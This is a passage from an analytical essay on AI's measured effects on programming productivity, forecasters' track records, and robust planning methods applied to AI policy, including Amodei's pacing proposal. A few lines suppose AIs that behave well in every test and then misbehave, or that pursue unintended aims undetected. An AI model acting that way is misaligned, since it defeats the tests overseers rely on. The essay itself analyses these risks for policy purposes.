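Asking people directly has the opposite problem. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers that spring, the typical respondent said that AI made tasks three times as fast. When asked about the value of their work, which is closer to what employers care about, respondents typically reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. The gap makes sense if people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as building an elaborate chart. Respondents also thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown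 among a different group. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave everyone the same task, speeding up a program that trains an AI model, and randomly assigned which model would help them. People using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. This was a small pilot on one task, and it compared two AI models rather than work with and without AI.

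The experts who predicted a speed-up in 2025 were therefore wrong about the tools they were asked about, though their prediction was probably right for the tools that came a year later. Anyone who used the first trial to argue that AI doesn't help programmers would have been out of date within months.

### From written code to software that people use

Faster programmers don't necessarily produce much more software. In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed changes accepted into the company's code). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

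The company reached the target, but only in the tenth month. The announcement itself changed little. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with practice, though older parts of the code barely benefited. The added pull requests were larger than before, so the engineers didn't reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The company didn't limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound for other companies.

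Reviewing these changes became harder. Each reviewer handled about twice as many, people increasingly approved them without comment, and automated checks soon covered more changes than people did. The share of changes the company later had to undo didn't rise, which is reassuring, but some faults take longer to show up than the study lasted.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied the records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who had started using AI with similar developers a year earlier. The gains from AI shrank at almost every step between writing code and releasing software.

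| Measure | Output after adopting all three generations of AI tools, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Their explanation is that people still have to decide what to build, check it and release it, and these steps limit total output. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, and the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human attention.

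A simplified, one-stage version shows how strict that limit is. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort spent on checking and releasing it, with equal weight on each and both starting at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−⅓)

If AI doubles the code and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Ten times as much code raises output by 26%, and an unlimited amount would add almost nothing more. Only a change in human effort, or an AI that can do part of the checking and releasing, can raise output much further.

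The number of releases is an imperfect measure, since each release may contain more than it used to. But Demirer and colleagues also checked four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either many of the new apps were poor or customers had not found them yet.

### The misses of a sceptic

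People who dismiss AI have also made bad forecasts. Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster, is one of the AI industry's best-known critics. The programmer Dan Luu, who had earlier graded futurists such as Kurzweil and found them mostly wrong, did the same for Zitron in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* Luu says he doesn't work at an AI company and has no particular stake in one beyond ordinary index funds.

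In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said firms like Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow and were turning to AI in desperation. In the first half of 2026, revenue grew 30% from a year earlier at Meta, 23% at Google's parent company and 18% at Microsoft. Zitron had cited an outside firm's estimate of Facebook's users as evidence of Meta's decline, but Luu considers the estimate too inaccurate to show a fall.

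Tsai (2026), in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions*, quotes more of Luu's list. Zitron thought that Cursor, an AI coding tool, could not plausibly sell for as much as $10 billion, but it sold for $60 billion in 2026. He expected the AI bubble to burst by the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic went public in November. In January 2026 he said that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago", six months after AI had reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad.

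Zitron's popularity supports the view that confident, one-sided forecasters get more attention. Tsai quotes a magazine profile that describes him as a regular choice for programmes that want someone to talk about the bubble bursting. Heer, in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, complains that more careful critics of AI's finances get less attention. Their arguments may still prove right. A reader whom Tsai quotes thinks, without relying on Zitron's dates, that cheap models will take much of the big companies' business and that lenders could lose heavily if too many data centres are built.

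Recht, who compared AI forecasts with *The Population Bomb*, objects to grading critics as forecasters. *The Reverent in the Right* (Recht, 2026) argues that critics' diagnoses of who has power and why are not forecasts. That is a reasonable defence of a critic who explains how companies profit from fear of AI, but not of one who names a price for Cursor or a date for a crash.

Zitron's more recent claims are harder to check. Heer quotes him as saying that language models are probably a $30 billion-a-year industry once you remove "all of the insane financialization". OpenAI and Anthropic alone were taking in money at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, but he could attribute any amount of that to financialization.

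### Does a slow economy vindicate the normal-technology view?

By late 2026 AI had solved famous problems in mathematics, but the programmers who used it most were releasing only perhaps a third more software. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expected, and the GitHub figures are some of the best evidence for their view that the speed of adoption determines how fast AI changes work and society.

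But the people Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with expected a similar 2026. Kokotajlo's essay described a year with AI assistants everywhere, a booming stock market and no acceleration in world economic growth. He later commented that AI took over in his unfinished chapter for 2027. If he and Narayanan and Kapoor would each have given a 90% chance to the economy still looking fairly ordinary at the end of 2026, that outcome favours neither side. It counts mainly against people like Altman and Benioff, who expected visible effects sooner.

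The normal-technology view is also hard to confirm because its claims are so modest. Narayanan and Kapoor describe its core as almost tautological, and say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it. They have made some riskier forecasts, including that AI will not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people at predicting events such as elections. AI systems have already matched superforecasters on one standard set of questions, so that forecast has not failed yet but could soon. They also forecast that AI will take decades to transform most fields, but four years after ChatGPT it is far too early to judge that.

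Seeing whether the delays shrink as AI improves would help tell the views apart, and there are some signs that they do. The first generation of coding tools, which only completed lines of code, raised releases by about 10%, and all three generations together raised them by 30%. At the company that He and colleagues studied, software took over much of the reviewing within months, although nobody knows yet whether it reviews as well as people do. If AI can do the checking, the limit in Demirer and colleagues' model becomes whatever people still have to do.

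Collier and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much to trust the past when forecasting AI's effects. Kokotajlo said that economists who had dismissed claims as too extraordinary two hundred years ago would not have believed anything that followed. Collier answered that at almost any moment in history, people would have been right to predict that they would not live through an Industrial Revolution. Both are right, so the ordinary growth of the past few years is only weak evidence about the next ten.

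Delays in adopting AI should shrink first in AI research, because the companies that build the tools can use them immediately without anyone's permission. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's study of Anthropic found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. However, METR's estimate of how much progress had sped up fell from about 2 times to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models, and much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Hospitals have patients to protect, laws to follow and older systems to replace, so faster research at Anthropic would be weak evidence of how soon they will change.

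## How to plan when neither camp's future may arrive

Nobody knows whether faster AI research will change hospitals and offices in three years or in thirty, but governments have to decide now how to treat the companies that build AI. They can do this without choosing a forecast. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the research institute RAND, suggests that planners ask which of today's choices will serve them well in the long run instead of asking what the future will bring.

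Robust decision making is a method for planning under deep uncertainty, which means that people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how good each outcome would be. The AI dispute involves all three kinds of uncertainty, and the camps don't even agree on what would be a disaster.

Lempert and Popper trace the method to the early 1990s, when they were separately studying climate change and eastern Europe's move from communism to markets. Long-range planning can succeed without an accurate forecast. Lempert and colleagues cite the Western policy of containing Soviet communism until its own contradictions brought it down, which worked after forty years through good planning, skill and luck. Nobody had to know when the collapse would come, or whether Archie Brown or William Odom was right about Gorbachev. But this is one success chosen in hindsight,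 and the policy came close to ending in nuclear war several times.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Lempert and colleagues look for a robust plan, which does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures. In a conventional analysis, planners look for the plan that would do best if their best guess about the future came true. That plan may do very badly if the guess is wrong.

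Analysts begin by listing the available strategies, the uncertainties the planner can't control, the measures of success, and how these might affect one another. A computer combines them into hundreds to millions of scenarios, each pairing one strategy with one guess about how the world works. The analysts pick a promising strategy and have the computer search for futures in which it does badly. They revise the strategy to address those failures and search again.

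Lempert and colleagues tested this on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. The main uncertainties included how fast the world economy would grow and how quickly pollution per unit of output would fall. They first tried fixed strategies, from continuing current policy to a crash effort to cut pollution, and none worked across the whole range of futures. They then tried setting a ten-year milestone for the environment and adjusting policy every year to reach it. This also failed in some futures, so they added a "safety valve" that relaxes the policy if it costs too much. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, describe such a valve as a way to make sure emissions fall without the cuts becoming too expensive.

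The strategy with the safety valve did well in most of the futures under four different ways of judging outcomes. People playing the part of interested groups then invented surprises that broke with current trends, and the analysts tested the strategy against those too. It still did badly in a few futures, and the analysts described the bet a government would be making if it chose not to prepare for them.

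Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simple model and offered no policy advice based on it. The method also depends on the model's assumptions. If every scenario assumes that energy use follows economic growth, as the American energy forecasts of the 1970s did, even a million scenarios will leave out a future in which it doesn't, just as dozens did then.

### Assumptions, pathways and signposts

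Lempert and colleagues credit part of their approach to their RAND colleague James Dewar, who developed assumption-based planning. It starts from a plan that already exists, and it has five steps:

1. List the assumptions that the plan depends on.
2. Pick out the ones that could fail during the plan's lifetime.
3. For each of these, choose a signpost, an observable event, fixed in advance, that triggers a change of plan.
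4. Look for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. Look for hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Suppose the council of a town of 100,000 people plans new schools because it expects the local factory to expand. If the factory has not applied for a building permit by next June, that could be the council's signpost to stop work on the schools. Selling the factory cheap land to encourage the expansion would be a shaping action. Designing the schools so that they can become clinics would be a hedging action in case the expansion doesn't happen. If the factory shut and pensioners moved in, the town would have space for its doctors, even though nobody on the council had forecast the pensioners' arrival.

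In 2013 the Dutch water researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and three colleagues described adaptive pathways, which extend this idea over a longer sequence of decisions. For each measure, the planners work out the conditions under which it will stop being good enough, and which other measures they could switch to before that happens. They draw the possible routes on a chart that looks like a metro map.

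For example, a sea wall may protect a town until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. One camp expects a rise of 5 millimetres a year, which the wall could withstand for a hundred years, and the other expects 10, which it could withstand for fifty. A new wall takes twenty years to plan and build, and at the faster rate the sea rises 20 centimetres in that time. The council should therefore start work when the sea has risen by 30 centimetres. Both camps can accept that rule, because tide gauge readings will determine when work starts. If the sea rises at the slower rate, the new wall will be ready twenty years before the town needs it.

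London uses a plan of this kind. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which runs the Thames Barrier, adopted the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which sets out several courses of action through the century for different rates of sea-level rise, with regular reviews to choose between them. After the first full review, in 2023, the agency brought forward the date for raising the river defences upstream of the Barrier to 2050, fifteen years earlier than first planned. The agency adjusted its plan while there was still time to build, but this is a modest result after a decade, and it doesn't show that the plan was cheaper than building a bigger scheme at the outset.

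Planners have worse signposts for when to act on AI than on sea-level rise. METR's estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up varied with how hard the analysts assumed the tests were, so it would have been unclear whether a rule that took effect at 1.5 times the old pace applied. AI can also change faster than governments act. If an ability doubles every four months and a new rule takes a year, the ability will grow eightfold before the rule takes effect, so work on the rule has to start by the time the ability reaches an eighth of the dangerous level.

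People also ignore signposts that don't commit them to any action. Scott Aaronson recalls computer scientists who had said when it would be time to panic, but not what anyone should do then.

### A regret table for AI

Planners can compare strategies without agreeing on probabilities by calculating each one's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best strategy for the future that arrives. The payoffs in this table are invented, and the regrets are in brackets.

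| Strategy | Fast benign growth | Dangerous AI | Slow, uneven change | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race ahead | 100 (0) | −100 (160) | 30 (0) | 160 |
| Halt | 0 (100) | 60 (0) | 0 (30) | 100 |
| Advance in stages, with signposts | 80 (20) | 40 (20) | 25 (5) | 20 |

If AI proves dangerous, halting scores 60 and racing scores −100, so a country that raced ends up 160 points worse off than one that halted. The staged plan isn't the best choice in any of the three futures, but it is never far behind the best.

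The staged plan doesn't depend on a forecast halfway between the two camps, so the doubts that *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* raises about a middle ground aren't an objection to it.

The table leaves out harm that comes without warning, such as an AI that behaves well in every test and then misbehaves. The signposts would not show the danger until too late. Suppose that in this future racing scores −60, halting 40 and the staged plan −50. The staged plan's regret there is 90, which raises its worst regret from 20 to 90. That is still the lowest of the three, but only slightly below halting's 100, while racing's is 160.

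There is some reason to take that fourth future seriously. In their joint statement of November 2025, both the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor expected AIs to remain misaligned, meaning they would pursue aims their makers did not intend, often in ways tests don't detect.

The result also depends on which strategies are on the list. Suppose someone adds a plan to spend everything on shelters, which scores 55 if harm comes without warning, 0 with dangerous AI, and −50 in both the fast benign future and the slow future. Its worst regret is 150, so hardly anyone would choose it. But it raises the best available score in the no-warning future from 40 to 55. The staged plan's regret there rises to 105, so halting, still at 100, now comes first. Whoever writes the list can therefore influence the result, even by adding a plan that nobody wants.

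The table also has a single planner who controls all AI development, a simplification that matters more for AI than for sea walls. If one country halts while another races and the AI proves dangerous, the country that halted may still get the −100.

### What the rival forecasters both wanted

Nearly half of the joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, concerns policy, though it is better known for its forecasts. Both teams wanted developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors to examine systems during and at the end of training. They wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside researchers who test the models, and governments with enough technical staff to follow what the companies are doing. They agreed that current AIs should not control nuclear weapons, data centres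 or government decisions on their own, that companies should not let AIs rapidly improve AI in secret, and that governments should watch for this.

These policies do fairly well in every column of the table. If AI changes the world slowly, companies will have written some reports that few people needed. If it changes the world quickly, governments will find out sooner. Better information also helps show which future is arriving. The two teams said they were working on measures to tell their futures apart, which would be signposts if governments tied decisions to them.

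The agreement between these two teams is weaker support for the listed policies than it looks, because accelerationists took no part in it. Marc Andreessen would probably object to some of them. The two teams might also share a mistaken assumption, such as that a government will act on a danger once it learns of it. They also disagree about how much these policies can achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor think that controls other than alignment will help to manage AI's effects, while the *AI 2027* team expects such controls to fail as AIs become much more capable than people.

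### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further than the joint statement. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve AI more slowly so that work on its risks can keep up. On 30 November, he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AIs improving AI, and a way to pace the most advanced models as a whole.

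The speed limit would bar a company from using a much stronger model to help build more capable ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training it, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Amodei had considered capping the computing power companies use to make AI more capable, but now prefers an agency that blocks a model when its abilities pass a threshold and its safeguards have not kept up. Parekh points out that this comes close to a licence to train.

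This is the staged plan from the regret table, with ability thresholds as signposts and blocking a model as the response. Parts of it appeal to people who disagree about almost everything else. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) supports the first three elements and calls the waiting period promising, though he and his *AI 2027* colleagues want much more. Narayanan, from the normal-technology side, thinks that AI improving itself with no people involved is easier and more important to regulate than the amount of computing power. Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) uses the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" to defend pacing on accelerationist grounds.

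David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets the state to write rules that protect it from competitors. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote him as saying the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

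The point about fixed costs is sound. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, and a start-up with $50 million spends all of it. How much this matters depends on who has to comply. A law that covered only the few companies training the strongest models would not apply to a firm that adapts a small model for a hospital. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. A law that covered those models would burden small companies, as Sacks fears.

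Some of Amodei's proposals are odd choices for a company seeking protection, which would ask for one weak national rule and immunity from lawsuits. According to Parekh, Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can add to, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. But fifty sets of state rules would also burden small firms more than Anthropic.

Critics on the other side also have doubts about who is proposing the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and thinks people should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. A rule can be good whatever its author's motives, but those motives are a reason to have someone else write the details.

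Voluntary steps have been small so far. The leading companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September to police themselves. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic is adopting a waiting period of 14 days, not 60 to 90. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but Parekh notes that they specified no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement.

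### Half measures, lost lives and choices that can't be undone

Catastrophists object that the stages are far too short. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's first essay to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver should stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) judged that the figure of 50 had been too generous to Amodei. If AI escapes human control after six more generations of models, and each generation waits 14 days, the total delay is 84 days.

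Lifland's estimates are even smaller, because companies would keep doing research with their older models during each wait. If applied from now on, the 14-day wait would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's six-week training delay would add only two or three days, since other research would continue. These estimates come from the *AI 2027* team's model and have wide margins of error, but even if they are several times too low, the proposed staged plan is a weak version of the one in the table. A score of 40 with dangerous AI depends on the stages giving people enough time to fix the problems they find.

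Lifland thinks that would take many years. Since China is not nearly that far behind, he concludes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown, and resume as slowly as it safely can if the talks fail. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this belief without arguing for it. Catastrophists also disagree about whether one company should stop alone. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has argued against it, and Häggström is for it.

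Accelerationists object that any delay means people die who could have been saved, and Amodei accepts this. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If a future AI would save a million lives a year, a waiting period that delays it by four months would lead to about 333,000 more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by more than one in 24,000.

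That sum proves less than it seems to, because nobody can estimate a risk to within one part in 24,000. An accelerationist may also think that delay doesn't lower the risk, or that it raises the risk by letting a less careful country take the lead. The sum would also justify much longer delays than Amodei wants. Still, the 333,000 deaths matter, and they would be for nothing if nobody did any safety work during the delay.

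Much of the disagreement is about whether a pause in AI development can be undone. Katja Grace argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that people would not forget about something so valuable and would start again when it was safe. She compares those who fear never restarting to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can't get warm again. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), wolajacy answers that investment momentum drives much of today's progress, so a pause would scare off investors and make restarting hard. The post also argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

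In the regret table, the halt scores 0 in the fast benign future because it is assumed to last. If Grace is right and governments could lift it after a couple of years, it might score 70 there and 20 in the slow future. Its worst regret across all four futures would then fall from 100 to 30, far below the staged plan's 90. If wolajacy is right, the 0 is roughly accurate or even too high. Evidence about how past halts ended would help more than another forecast of AI's abilities, though a halt in an industry this large may have no close precedent.

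### When to follow one camp outright

A regret table gives a far-fetched future as much influence as a likely one, so it is a poor guide for someone with good evidence about the odds. If the chance left over after dangerous AI is split evenly between the other two original futures, fast benign growth and slow change, then racing has the best average score when the chance of dangerous AI is below about 8%, halting when it is above about 72%, and the staged plan in between. A catastrophist who puts the danger at 90% would be right, by that estimate, to reject the staged plan, because it scores 41 on average and halting scores 54. An accelerationist who puts it at 1% would also be right to reject it, because it scores 52 and racing scores 63.

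Both camps may be overconfident. A catastrophist as overconfident as Tetlock's experts should lower a 90% forecast to 70%, and the staged plan then comes out slightly ahead. An accelerationist who says 1% but should say 10% should also switch to the staged plan. Harm that comes without warning strengthens the catastrophists' case. If that is the only danger, halting beats the staged plan once the probability of such harm exceeds about 37%.

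Hedging is a mistake when the evidence has settled the question. By the 2000s, a planner who gave equal weight to the climate models and to a future without warming would have prepared badly. Some choices need no compromise because one option does best in every future. For example, nobody on either team behind the joint statement proposed giving AIs control of nuclear weapons in stages.

Sometimes the middle option is the worst one. A sea wall half as high as the flood costs money and still leaves the town under water, so the council should either build it to full height or move people away. If Lifland is right that making superintelligence safe takes many years, a delay of a few months might have the same problem. He still supports the delay, partly because companies would learn how to carry one out, and he wants governments to extend it.
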